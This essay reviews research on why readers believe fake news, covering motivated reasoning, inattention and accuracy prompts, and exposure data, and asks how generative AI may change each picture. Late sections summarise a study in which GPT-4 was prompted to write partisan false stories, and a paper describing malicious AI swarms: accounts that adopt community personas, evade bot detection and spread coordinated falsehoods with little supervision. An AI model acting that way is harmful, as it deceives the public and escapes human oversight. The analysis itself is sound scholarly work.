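Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got very similar ratings. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.2 points above the other, and opponents rated it 2.8 points below. But they reject the conclusion that mixed evidence pushes the two sides' opinions further apart, because Lord and colleagues gave everybody the same mixture and so had no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for and against deterrence, both supporters and opponents shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they saw. They also found no convincing evidence of a backlash in their experiments on gun control and the minimum wage.

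Another objection is that Lord and colleagues asked students how much their opinions had changed, instead of measuring the opinions before and after. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured the change directly has found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, say that real polarisation does occur after mixed evidence, but infrequently.

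I would not expect these objections to trouble the view much where fake news is concerned.

Researchers disagree about whether evidence moves people's general opinions away from what it supports. But a reader of fake news first has to decide whether to believe a particular item, and the finding that people rate evidence more highly when it fits their opinions has held up well.

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied how the same people chose and judged political arguments. They ran two experiments with 262 students in total, using arguments about gun control and affirmative action from real organisations such as the National Rifle Association. They told the students to be even-handed because the students would have to explain the issue to others. In one task, students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, knowing only which organisation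 each came from. The third of students who knew most about politics chose 70–75% of their arguments from groups on their own side. Taber and Lodge call this a confirmation bias, though most researchers would call it selective exposure.

In another task, students rated four arguments on each side. Those with strong opinions or good political knowledge found their own side's arguments stronger, although students overall rated the two sides about equally. They also spent four to seven seconds (25–50%) longer on an opposing argument than on one from their own side. When students in the second experiment wrote down their thoughts, they wrote more about opposing arguments, and almost all of it was criticism.

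Taber and Lodge measured opinions directly, with the same six questions before and after each task, and still found polarisation. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments on affirmative action, opinions became about 27% more extreme. Students who had judged the arguments more evenly did not become more extreme. These comparisons had only about 40 people per group, and some differences were significant only by a lenient test, so they are weaker evidence than the ratings and reading times.

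Knowing more did not make the students less biased. Taber and Lodge think it gave them more ways to rebut arguments they disliked. Kahan (2013) similarly found the most ideologically motivated thinking among people who scored highest in cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first answer. If that result holds for fake news, asking readers to think harder could make their judgements more biased.

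Believing what fits one's opinions is not always irrational. Taber and Lodge acknowledge that a person who has thought carefully about an issue has good reason to trust her opinion over a political opponent's claim. A well-informed reader should be harder to convince that the earth is flat than that it is round. She goes wrong when she uses her opinion to interpret new evidence and then counts that evidence as independent support for the opinion.

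### A model of ambiguous evidence

Economists have shown how far this double counting can lead. Their starting point is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

In 1999 Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag described a person who follows the rule but sometimes misreads evidence against her current belief as evidence for it, without noticing. Roland Fryer, Philipp Harms and Matthew Jackson (2019) limited the mistake to ambiguous evidence. In their model, a person takes such evidence as support for whatever she already thinks more likely, remembers only that interpretation and then updates normally. Manghi builds on this mechanism in his analysis of how people classify news.

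Suppose a city has changed its bail law, and Ruth thinks it 60% likely that the change has raised crime, while Carl thinks it 40% likely. Both read the same four reports. Each report is ambiguous, saying for instance that burglaries rose while car thefts fell, so it should not change their beliefs. But Ruth reads each one as showing that the law has raised crime, and Carl reads each as showing that it has not. Suppose also that a report supporting either conclusion is twice as likely to appear if that conclusion is true as if it is false. Ruth's odds that the law has raised crime then double with each report, from 1.5 to 24, which takes her from 60% to 96%. Carl's odds halve each time, which takes him from 40% to 4%.

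| Ambiguous reports read | Ruth's belief that the law raised crime | Carl's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% |

They started 20 percentage points apart and are now 92 points apart, though neither has learned anything. Both then read a clear study of the same weight, which finds that the law did not raise crime. Ruth drops to 92% and Carl to 2%. Both move towards the evidence, as people did in Guess and Coppock's experiments, but they still disagree almost completely. The model is therefore consistent with both a growing gap and sensible responses to clear evidence.

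The order of the items also matters. If Ruth had read the clear study first, her confidence in the claim would have dropped from 60% to 43%. She would then have taken all four ambiguous reports as evidence against it and ended below 5% instead of at 92%.

The example is extreme because Ruth gives an ambiguous report as much weight as a clear one. If each ambiguous report raised her odds by only a fifth, she would end at 76%. If she could remember such reports as unclear, they would not change her belief at all. How much real readers' beliefs drift depends on how often they remember ambiguous reports as unclear, which the model cannot estimate.

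Under this model, Ruth need not want the law to fail. She may be trying hard to get the answer right. The model differs in this from motivated reasoning, where a stronger wish for accuracy should help. Experiments that pay people for correct answers can show whether wanting to be accurate makes a difference, though payment cannot help a reader who has no way of telling what an ambiguous item means.

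The model applies to fake news when readers cannot easily tell that it is false. *More than true or false* notes that misinformation is often partly true or hard to discredit. Ruth may count an invented story about a burglar out on bail as evidence and dismiss an equally invented story about an innocent man in jail as propaganda.

### What AI might change

People who hold this view predict that generative AI will make the problem worse, because a model can write a version of a false story to fit each audience's opinions. Manghi's experiment shows how little work this takes. His prompt asked GPT-4 for a false news item about a given policy that supported one end of a political scale. To get a story for the other side, he only had to name the other end in the prompt. A human forger would also have had to know what the other side finds plausible.

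A hypothetical calculation shows what a forger might gain by matching false stories to readers' opinions. Suppose readers open 70% of the stories that fit their opinions and 30% of those that don't. Of the false stories they open, they believe 40% of those that fit and 20% of those that don't. If the forger shows one version of a story to 100 people evenly divided in opinion, 28% of the half it suits and 6% of the other half will believe it, or 17 people in total. If each half sees a version that suits it, 28 people will believe the version they see. The 11 extra believers come entirely from the matching, since neither version has to be more persuasive than the original.

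Better writing might strengthen readers' preference for fake news that fits their opinions. In Hart and colleagues' data, people showed a clear preference for their own side when the information came from experts, and none when it came from novices or peers. Readers who would like a story to be true may similarly ignore a crude fake but be drawn to a polished imitation of a newspaper. This is an extrapolation, since Hart and colleagues coded the expertise of the source rather than the quality of the prose. Under the model of ambiguous evidence, AI would do harm by making readers unsure about stories they could otherwise see were false.

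The prediction could fail because a forger still has to get each version to the right people, and AI makes fakes easier to write but not necessarily easier to distribute. Committed partisans also had plenty of stories that fit their opinions before 2022. If their time for news is limited, AI-generated fakes may mostly displace human-written ones.

Overload might also make readers rely more on their opinions. If a reader has no time to check a story, the easiest way to judge it is by what she already thinks. Hurry would also leave more stories ambiguous, since she would skip the five minutes' research that could settle many of them. This is again a prediction about news, but research on selective exposure gives it some support. Hart and colleagues found that people more strongly preferred information that agreed with them when they had more items to choose from. They suggest that a long list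 may strain people's attention, so that they fall back on assuming that whatever disagrees with them is probably unreliable. A long list might instead just remind people of their opinions.

Time pressure had a similar effect in an experiment by Smith, Fabrigar and colleagues (2007) that Hart and colleagues include. It raised the preference from d = 0.15 to 0.33 among people with no particular task, and from 0.26 to 0.99 among those who expected to express their opinion.

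Haste may affect biased judgement differently from biased choice. Taber and Lodge's students needed extra seconds to find flaws in arguments they disliked, and a reader rushing through a feed does not have that time. She might open a more one-sided set of stories but challenge fewer of the ones she disagrees with. Overload would then raise her belief in fake news that contradicts her opinions as well as fake news that fits them. Hart and colleagues suggest, however, that distraction could weaken selective exposure by making it harder for people to recall their opinions.

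## The view that readers err because they do not stop to think

In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), Pennycook and Rand argue that most people who believe fake news have hardly thought about it, rather than reasoned their way into it to protect an opinion. They judge a headline quickly and intuitively, when a little more thought would often show that it is false. Dan Kahan's work on ideologically motivated thinking suggests nearly the opposite, that people who reason more should be better at persuading themselves of a false story that suits their side.

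### Reflection and congruent news

Pennycook and Rand tested the two predictions on 802 Americans in January 2017 and another 2,644 that summer. They used the standard headline experiment, in which some headlines suited Democrats and others suited Republicans. Participants also answered seven questions from two versions of the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people check their first answer. The test's best-known question asks for the price of a ball if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

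The table shows how test scores correlated with belief in false headlines and with discernment.

| Group | Belief in congruent fake news | Belief in incongruent fake news | Discernment, congruent news | Discernment, incongruent news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters, first study | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Trump supporters, first study | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Clinton supporters, second study | −0.20 | −0.21 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
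| Trump supporters, second study | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The numbers in the first column are all negative, although the −0.08 is not statistically significant. They should be positive if reasoning mainly protects opinions. Reflective people also rated true headlines about the same as other people did or slightly higher, so they were not simply more suspicious of everything.

Over all headlines, test scores correlated only modestly with discernment, at 0.27 in the first study and 0.22 in the second, so they account for only about 5–7% of the differences in discernment between people. Reflective people might also differ in other ways, such as being better with numbers. Controlling for age, gender, education and ideology reduced the link only slightly, but experiments that hurry only some readers are a better test of whether thinking itself helps.

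*Beyond “Fake News”* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) reports two further studies with 1,973 Americans, which added hyperpartisan headlines to the true and false ones. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a survey of this research, counts these results as support for the original finding but cites Calvillo and Smelter as finding the opposite.

In both of the original studies, people were better at telling true news from false when it suited their own politics. Pennycook and Rand take this as evidence against motivated reasoning, but it is only limited evidence, because a Democrat could be good at separating true from false stories that flatter Democrats and still have a lower threshold for believing all of them. Participants did rate fake news that suited their own side as more accurate than fake news that suited the other. Pennycook and Rand suggest that this is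 because the two sides have different ideas of what is plausible, though later reanalyses of headline data find that opinion matters as well as reflection.

They also have to explain why Kahan and others found more polarisation among reflective people on subjects such as climate change. They answer that ordinary people know too little climate science for extra thought to help, whereas many fake headlines are implausible enough for anyone to see through. Another possibility, which Kahan suggested to them, is that asking people whether a headline is accurate makes them more analytical and objective than usual.

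### Thinking about sharing

Social media users constantly decide what to share but seldom have to say whether a headline is accurate. Pennycook, Epstein and Mosleh (2021) asked some people about accuracy and others about sharing. Whether a headline matched people's politics changed their willingness to share it by 19.3 percentage points, while whether it was true changed it by only 5.9. Truth had a much larger effect on the answers of those asked about accuracy. According to *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, the average rating of even a small group of laypeople can agree with fact-checkers as well as fact-checkers agree with each other.

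Most people say they care a great deal whether what they share is true, and Pennycook and Rand believe them. They argue that people can recognise much false news but are thinking about something else when they share it, such as how many likes it will get.

In *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, Bell and Buchner (2024) noticed that the gap between judging accuracy and sharing might have a simpler explanation in how the questions were worded. Researchers had asked whether a claim was accurate "to the best of your knowledge", but whether people "would consider" sharing a story. Bell and Buchner tried both wordings with both questions on 451 people, mostly German students. The wording made no difference to how well people judged accuracy, but people distinguished better between true and false statements when the sharing question contained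 "to the best of your knowledge". The original wording had therefore exaggerated the gap. Bell and Buchner still think the result favours the inattention account, because a few words were enough to make people pay more attention to accuracy.

Thinking about sharing can also make people worse at judging accuracy. Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment*, showed 3,157 Americans headlines about politics and COVID-19. Some participants only judged accuracy, while others also said whether they would share each headline. MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy* reports that people who answered the sharing question first were 35% worse at telling true from false. Those who answered it second were 18% worse, perhaps because they were still thinking about sharing when they saw the next headline.

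Asking people whether they would share a headline made them more likely to believe some headlines but less likely to believe others, which looks more like general distraction. Rand told MIT News that the evidence does not support another explanation, that people claimed to believe a headline because they had just said they would share it. In *Social media*, a commentary on the experiment, Reyna (2023) adds that focusing on accuracy helps people recognise what they already know.

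Given this result, the participants in *Lazy, not biased* were probably somewhat less discerning than they could have been, because they said whether they would share each headline just after judging its accuracy.

### Accuracy prompts

In the usual accuracy prompt, people rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline before they decide what they would share. In other prompts, they say how important accuracy is to them, are told that most people value it, or watch a 30-second video.

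Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, pooled all 20 experiments their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. They converted answers to a scale from 0 (least willing to share) to 1 (most willing).

| Average willingness to share | Without a prompt | With a prompt |
|---|---|---|
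| False headlines | 0.341 | 0.309 |
| True headlines | 0.396 | 0.404 |

Prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 10% and had no significant effect on true ones. Pennycook and Rand report that the gap in willingness to share true and false headlines grew by 72%, a large percentage because the gap was only about 0.05 to begin with. People kept roughly nine-tenths of their willingness to share false news, so either the prompts did not hold their attention or they had other reasons to share. In the eight experiments that checked attention, a third of participants failed most of the checks, and prompts had no significant effect on them.

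The effect was larger for congruent headlines, which is hard to explain if people share such news simply because they want it to be true. It was also larger among people who scored well on the cognitive reflection test, though even those who got every question wrong improved.

These experiments measured sharing rather than belief. The effect of an accuracy prompt on belief is hard to test with the standard headline experiment, because the control group must also think about accuracy when rating the headlines.

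Prompts still had some effect in a more realistic setting. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders to differentiate news* reports an experiment in which 1,524 people scrolled through a simulated feed that mixed news with ordinary social posts. A prompt reduced the sharing of false news by 8.8% compared with the control group, but did not affect which news people liked.

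Outside researchers had more trouble finding the effect. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated an experiment on COVID-19 headlines in which an accuracy prompt had nearly tripled the difference in people's willingness to share true and false news. With 701 participants, they found no significant effect. Under the rules of the replication project, they then recruited 882 more. In the combined sample, the difference was 1.4 times as large with the prompt as without it, an effect about half the original size. They did not correct for having tested the data twice, which makes a chance finding more likely. In a further analysis, the data were only 1.7 times as probable if the prompt worked as if it did not.

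Roozenbeek and colleagues also pointed out that the original researchers had predicted, before collecting data, that a prompt would make people less willing to share false headlines. Instead, it made them more willing to share true ones, and the published paper did not mention that the hypothesis had changed. In the replication, as in most of the pooled experiments, the improvement came from people being less willing to share false headlines. I therefore trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

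Researchers who disagreed about whether prompts work for Republicans analysed 21 experiments together, with 27,828 participants, in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. Prompts improved the quality of what Republicans or conservatives shared in all 70 versions of the analysis, but how well the usual single-headline prompt worked depended on party. Pennycook and Rand had found in their own pooled data that prompts were less effective for Republicans on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, though not in more representative samples.

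### When more thought raises belief

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier rejects the assumption that people believe things until they stop to think. In his theory of open vigilance, people start out wary of new information, and when they think harder they look mainly for reasons to accept it, so more thought should make them believe more.

Ding and Ge (2023), in *Are People Easily Duped by Disinformation?*, tested this theory in China. They gave 370 people two true news items and two false ones, one of which blamed rural cooking for hundreds of thousands of deaths. Some participants rated each item's credibility immediately, on a six-point scale, while others first read it aloud or answered questions about it, such as how important it was. This extra processing raised the average rating of the true items by about 0.71 points and of the false items by about 0.68.

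In a second study, 843 people rated the credibility of a vague story and then of a version with one added detail. One vague story, about making diamonds from hair, said that diamonds and hair share an element. The detailed version named the element, either correctly as carbon or wrongly as nitrogen. Overall, correct details raised credibility by 0.7 to 1.2 points and wrong ones made no significant difference. But among people who had not heard of the story and did not look it up, wrong details also raised credibility, by 0.2 to 0.4 points, though the smallest increase just missed significance.

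Sui (2026) found a similar pattern with AI-written articles. Participants in this survey experiment read an article about banking, politics or entertainment without being told who or what had written it. People who were more open-minded, more media-literate or more aware of fake news tended to process the article more deeply and to rate its quality or credibility higher. Sui worries that such readers may overestimate how far they can trust AI-generated news.

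Someone who shares Pennycook and Rand's view can reply that these studies measured credibility, not discernment, which is the ability to tell true from false. A high rating is a mistake only if the article does not deserve it, and an AI-written article can be accurate. In Ding and Ge's first study, the average gap between true and false items barely changed, from about 0.84 points to 0.87. Deeper processing had made people more willing to believe news in general without reducing their discernment.

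This reply is only partly successful, because Pennycook and Rand expect thinking to make people better at telling true news from false, and in this study it did not. The tasks may explain this, since reading a story aloud makes people attend to its words without making them ask whether it is true. The study also used only four news items, so it is weak evidence about news in general.

### Fakes without obvious slips

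A careful reader can catch a false story only if something in it looks wrong. Pennycook and Rand found evidence of this in the 44 political headlines from their two studies, which other people rated for how likely they were to be true. Reflective people were less inclined than others to believe the implausible headlines and more inclined to believe the plausible ones. The correlation between a headline's plausibility and the effect of reflection was about 0.8 among both Clinton and Trump supporters. The party a headline favoured made no significant difference.

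Most of the fake headlines were implausible. One was about a federal court in Pennsylvania granting the authority to remove Trump from office. If a language model writes a false story fluently and keeps its details consistent, a careful reader has fewer slips to notice. On this view, reflective readers would therefore lose much of their advantage when AI-generated fake news is plausible. They might even believe it more readily than other people do, as they did with plausible headlines in 2017. But that would be a bold extrapolation from the 2017 result, since nearly all of those headlines were true and the pattern was much weaker within the plausible headlines alone.

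Accuracy prompts should also work less well against plausible fakes. In the pooled experiments, prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people thought least accurate. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that a prompt will not help if most people who see it believe the falsehood. Added detail could make the problem worse, because a model can easily put a name, a place and a chemical element into a false story, and Ding and Ge's second study suggests that such details may make the story more credible to readers who know nothing about the subject.

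Fluent prose does not make an outrageous claim plausible, so readers who stop to think can recognise it as false. Forgers who want a story to spread still have a reason to make it sensational. AI helps forgers less with headlines than with full articles, because headlines are too short to contain many mistakes. Some forgers also make new kinds of mistake when they use AI, like the operators of DC Weekly, who left a model's notes in their articles. If Pennycook and Rand are right, reflection should help readers a good deal with crude or sensational fakes and much less with plausible ones, whether a person or a model wrote them.

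## The view that fake news reaches few people

In the standard headline experiment, researchers show fake news to every participant, so a high rate of belief there need not mean that fake news does much harm outside the laboratory. Sceptics of the alarm about fake news argue that most people rarely come across it and that those who see a lot of it have usually gone looking for it. They can accept nearly everything other researchers say about how readers judge a headline and still expect AI to make little difference.

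### Demand and supply

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that a larger supply of fake news would lead people to read more of it only if they wanted more than they could find, or if there was little of it before. Neither seems to be the case. Falsehoods were already plentiful and free online, and many went unnoticed. People who want fake news are easy to satisfy, because they care less about the particular story than about the broad narrative it supports. AI doesn't give them more time to read, and it probably doesn't make them want more fake news. Conspiracy theories show a similar pattern, since they are easy to find all over the world but more popular in more corrupt countries.

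Simon and colleagues argue that better fakes would not change much either. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades and often don't bother to use it well. Most people get their news from a handful of familiar outlets and would never see the improved fakes, and AI may also help those outlets improve. Reliable news is so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content for misleading content to overtake it. But this is a demanding test of harm, because fake news could mislead many more people than it does now and still be far less popular than real news.

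Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, returned to the argument after the elections of 2024 and concluded that the large effects people had predicted did not happen. They see attention as the main limit, since a false story has no effect until somebody notices it. Even messages that reach people tend to change little. In one experiment they cite, 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, and the effect was minimal. But those advertisements were meant to change votes, and a fake news story only has to make readers believe that something happened, which is probably easier.

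Much of the argument depends on trust in particular outlets, which a forger can't gain by using AI to improve a video. Simon and Altay point out that a poor phone video shared by the BBC has more influence than a high-quality one from an ordinary social media user, because people trust the BBC to have authenticated it.

Simon and Altay acknowledge that this protection is weaker when people don't know whom to trust, and that AI content could matter more in "data voids", where little other information is available. Breaking news often starts in a data void, which may be why searching online for very recent stories made people more likely to believe false ones in the experiments by Aslett and colleagues. A familiar outlet can also change hands, as happened to the news sites that Brown Brothers Media filled with AI-generated content. Simon and colleagues caution that their evidence comes mostly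 from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

### Records of what people read

The best evidence for limited exposure comes from software that records which web pages people visit. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, combined such records with a survey of 2,525 Americans. They counted visits to 490 websites that journalists, fact-checkers and other researchers had identified as untrustworthy. In the last weeks of the campaign and just after it, 44.3% of Americans read at least one article on these sites. On average, such articles made up 5.9% of what people read on sites about politics and other hard news.

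Exposure varied widely around that average. Untrustworthy conservative sites supplied 11.0% of the news that Trump supporters read and 0.8% of what Clinton supporters read. Among the tenth of Americans with the most conservative news diets, the figure was 20.9%, or an average of 91 articles each. The most conservative fifth made 62% of all visits to untrustworthy sites, or about six and a half times as many visits per person as everyone else.

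Selective exposure therefore has two opposite effects. It keeps most readers away from fake news, because they prefer outlets that rarely publish it, and they avoid it without having to judge a single story. But it also leads a minority of committed partisans back to fake news again and again. Reader A from the earlier example, who accepts 80% of true items and 40% of false ones, shows how much this matters. If 1% of the news she reads is false, only 0.5% of what she believes is false. If 20.9% is false, the figure rises to 11.7%, though she is no worse at judging news. (Not every article on an untrustworthy site is false, but she would probably also accept more than 40% of the false ones that suited her opinions.)

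People who read fake news also read other news. Among Trump supporters, 79.8% of those who read the most hard news visited an untrustworthy conservative site, compared with 30.9% of those who read the least. Visitors to untrustworthy sites spent an average of 64 seconds on each article, compared with 42 seconds on hard-news sites, so most did not click by accident and leave. Corrections rarely reached these readers. Guess and colleagues identified 111 people who had read an article that fact-checkers had found false, and only three of them also read the fact check.

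Researchers have found even greater concentration elsewhere. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French paper, lists many of the studies, including the sources for the second and fourth rows of this table. The third row comes from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, which also reports no meaningful relationship between seeing the campaign's posts and changes in attitudes or votes.

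| What researchers measured | Small group | Group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to untrustworthy sites, US, 2016 | 20% of people | 62% |
| Pages viewed on fake news sites, US, 2018 | 1% of people | 65% |
| Views of Russian campaign accounts on Twitter, 2016 | 1% of users | 70% |
| Fake news shared on Twitter, US, 2020 | 0.3% of users | 80% |

Visits to untrustworthy sites have also become less common. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,151 Americans around the 2020 election, and 26.2% visited such a site. The figure for 2024 was about 16%, according to the media researcher Axel Bruns's notes on a talk by Dahlke, *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Bruns, 2026). But Verasight's *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy sites* reports that 56% of 1,000 Americans surveyed thought the share had risen between 2020 and 2024,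 while 8% thought it had fallen.

*Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* reports that AI-generated sites reached more people than before but made up a small fraction of all visits to untrustworthy sites. By NewsGuard's count, the number of AI-written news sites had grown enormously before that election, but the audience for untrustworthy sites as a whole shrank, much as Simon and colleagues would predict. However, people who visited untrustworthy sites in 2024 did so more often than past visitors had. The number of AI-generated sites has also kept growing since then, so the 2024 records may understate how many people now read them.

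Other figures suggest that a large supply of fake news doesn't mean many people read it. The Reuters Institute's *Are fears about online misinformation in the US election overblown?* cites NewsGuard's estimate that 1,264 partisan websites were posing as American local news in June 2024. It also cites a Stanford study in which fewer than 4% of Americans had viewed such a site around the election. Search engines also seem to lead few people to unreliable sites by accident. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, the chance of visiting one was about 93% after a search aimed at finding such a site and 0.3% after any other search.

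A small audience can still do harm if it takes what it reads seriously. Dahlke and Hancock (2025), in *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs*, found that people who visited untrustworthy sites around the 2020 election were 17.3% more likely to believe that the certified winner had not won. This is an association, and some of these people may have visited the sites because they already doubted the result. Guess and colleagues could not settle whether fake news affected the 2016 vote, because their data ruled out only very large effects on support for Trump, of about ten percentage points or more. Browsing records are much better evidence of how many people visit such sites than of how the visits affect them.

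### Like-minded sources on Facebook

Browsing records do not show what people see while scrolling through social media. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) filled part of this gap with Facebook's data on all its active adult users in the United States. In the summer of 2020, the median user got 50.4% of the posts in their feed from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 14.7% from the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from their own side.

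These figures are based on who posted the content, whatever its subject, so a cousin's holiday photos count as like-minded content if the cousin votes the same way. News made up only 6.7% of what the median user saw, and explicitly political content 6.9%, so most of the like-minded content had little to do with news. False news was rarer still, at least about vaccines. In early 2021, according to a study listed in *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?*, links that fact-checkers had flagged received 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links on Facebook. Links to unreliable sites received 5.1%, which suggests that counting only fact-checked falsehoods misses a lot of doubtful material.

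Nyhan and colleagues also ran an experiment with 23,377 users. For three months around the election, they lowered the ranking of like-minded sources in some people's feeds, which reduced these sources' share of posts from 53.7% to 36.2%. Posts from sources that had repeatedly spread misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55% of what people saw. The change had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including belief in false claims that suited the person's party. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations. Meta, Facebook's owner, took part in the research but could not block the results.

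Sceptics can point out that people in the experiment still wanted agreeable content, since they were more likely to like, click on or share the like-minded posts that still reached them. However, the experiment is weak evidence about misinformation. Known spreaders of misinformation accounted for less than 1% of posts even in the unchanged feeds, so removing about a quarter of their posts could hardly have had much effect. Nyhan and colleagues add that increasing exposure to like-minded sources might do more harm than reducing it does good.

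### AI-generated posts on X

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied AI fakes that had already spread. They used Community Notes, a system on X in which users write notes explaining why a post is misleading. A note becomes visible to everyone once enough people with different perspectives have rated it helpful. Between January 2023 and January 2025, such notes appeared on 82,076 misleading posts. Drolsbach and colleagues used a language model to analyse the notes and found 6,024 posts (7.3%) with a note indicating AI-generated content. About seven in eight of these posts included an image or video.

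| | AI-generated posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of followers | 596,041 | 881,884 |
| Average age of account | 6.9 years | 8.3 years |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| Medium believability | 16.9% | 32.6% |
| High believability | about 6% | about 6% |

The accounts behind the AI-generated posts were smaller and newer on average than those behind other misleading posts, and leaned somewhat further to the right. They still averaged nearly 600,000 followers, though a few huge accounts probably explain much of that figure. After allowing for account size, topic and other differences, Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-generated posts received 12% more views, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes than other misleading posts.

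The flagged posts received 168 billion views in total, or about two million each. These figures are weaker evidence against the claim that fake news reaches few people than they seem, because posts that nobody notices are unlikely to get a note. The sample therefore shows how far AI-generated fakes spread once people have noticed them, not how far a typical one spreads. It also does not show how many different people saw these posts or what share of their feeds the posts made up.

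The believability ratings also need some caution. They came from a language model that had been told every post was misleading, though human coders who compared pairs of posts mostly agreed with its ratings. A larger problem is that Drolsbach and colleagues could identify an AI-generated post only if somebody had recognised it and said so in a note. If the note-writers didn't realise that a fake was AI-generated, it would count as an ordinary misleading post or would not appear in the data. This probably makes AI-generated posts look less believable than they are. The data also end in January 2025, and the software for making images and videos has improved since then.

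Even so, one result supports Simon and colleagues' doubts about quality. Across all 82,076 posts, the more believable ones received fewer likes and views than the least believable. A lack of realism does not seem to have limited a post's spread, and many people may have shared fake pictures because they were funny. If so, a post could get many views without deceiving many people.

### Feeds that choose for the reader

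The argument about demand assumes that people choose what they read. On social media they choose some of the accounts they follow, but software ranks the posts they see and friends share many of the links, so they can come across fake news without wanting it.

Guess and colleagues' own data contain evidence of this. Among Clinton supporters, 16.5% of those who used Facebook least visited an untrustworthy conservative site, compared with 45.7% of those who used it most. These readers were probably not looking for pro-Trump stories. Heavy Facebook users may visit more websites of every kind, but people had been on Facebook shortly before 15.1% of visits to articles on untrustworthy sites and only 5.9% of visits to hard-news articles. There was no such pattern for Google.

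*Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes an older experiment on Twitter with automated accounts that had no political preferences but started by following different news sources. Almost 15% of the links in the feeds of bots that started with the right-wing site Breitbart News came from low-credibility sources, significantly more than for bots that started elsewhere. There were only three bots in each group, and the researchers chose the first account each bot followed. Still, the result suggests that the choice of a first account to follow can expose people to a good deal of fake news they did not seek.

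Changes to feeds might also explain part of the decline in visits to untrustworthy sites. According to Bruns's notes, Facebook was the source of 16% of these visits in 2016 but only 3% more recently. Facebook had meanwhile made all kinds of news less prominent, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). If the company's decisions reduced people's exposure, other decisions could increase it again, even if demand for fake news did not grow. Platforms also seem to differ. *MurkySky* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2024 only about 2% of Bluesky links to NewsGuard-rated sites went to unreliable ones, whereas X became a more important route to untrustworthy sites in the 2024 browsing records.

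People may also be seeing fake news in places that browsing records do not cover. In Stanford University's *The 2020 election saw fewer people clicking on misinformation websites*, Moore and colleagues raise the possibility that fake news has moved to social media or to private messaging services such as WhatsApp. A person who reads a false headline while scrolling leaves no record of a visit. This is a good reason to treat 16% as a minimum for how many people saw any fake news around the 2024 election, but a weaker reason to think that most people see a great deal of it, because so little of the average Facebook feed was news.

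### Networks of AI-run accounts

Browsing records and feeds cover fake news that people or simple bots spread. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI could also change who spreads it. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Pennycook and Rand, who hold that readers err mostly through inattention, are among the 22 authors, so that view is compatible with worrying about how AI will change readers' information environment.

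Older bots could be detected because they posted the same text at the same times. Accounts in a swarm could join a community, pick up its slang and talk about ordinary things for months before mentioning politics. Readers would then see a false story without looking for it, posted by accounts they had come to regard as fellow members. If many such accounts appeared to agree, readers might take this as a sign of what people like them believed.

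Agreement is good evidence only when it comes from independent sources. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 20% likely to be true, and that each account is twice as likely to support it if it is true as if it is false. Support from five independent accounts would double her odds five times, from 1 to 4 against to 8 to 1 in favour, or 89%. If one operator runs all five, they should count as a single account and raise her belief only to 33%. Because she cannot see who runs the accounts, she can reason correctly and still be badly wrong.

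Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments respond. They do not measure how a working swarm affects readers. The closest evidence is Dash and colleagues' experiment, in which reworded campaign posts made agreement seem more common without significantly raising belief overall. However, that experiment lasted only one sitting, and a swarm could continue for years.

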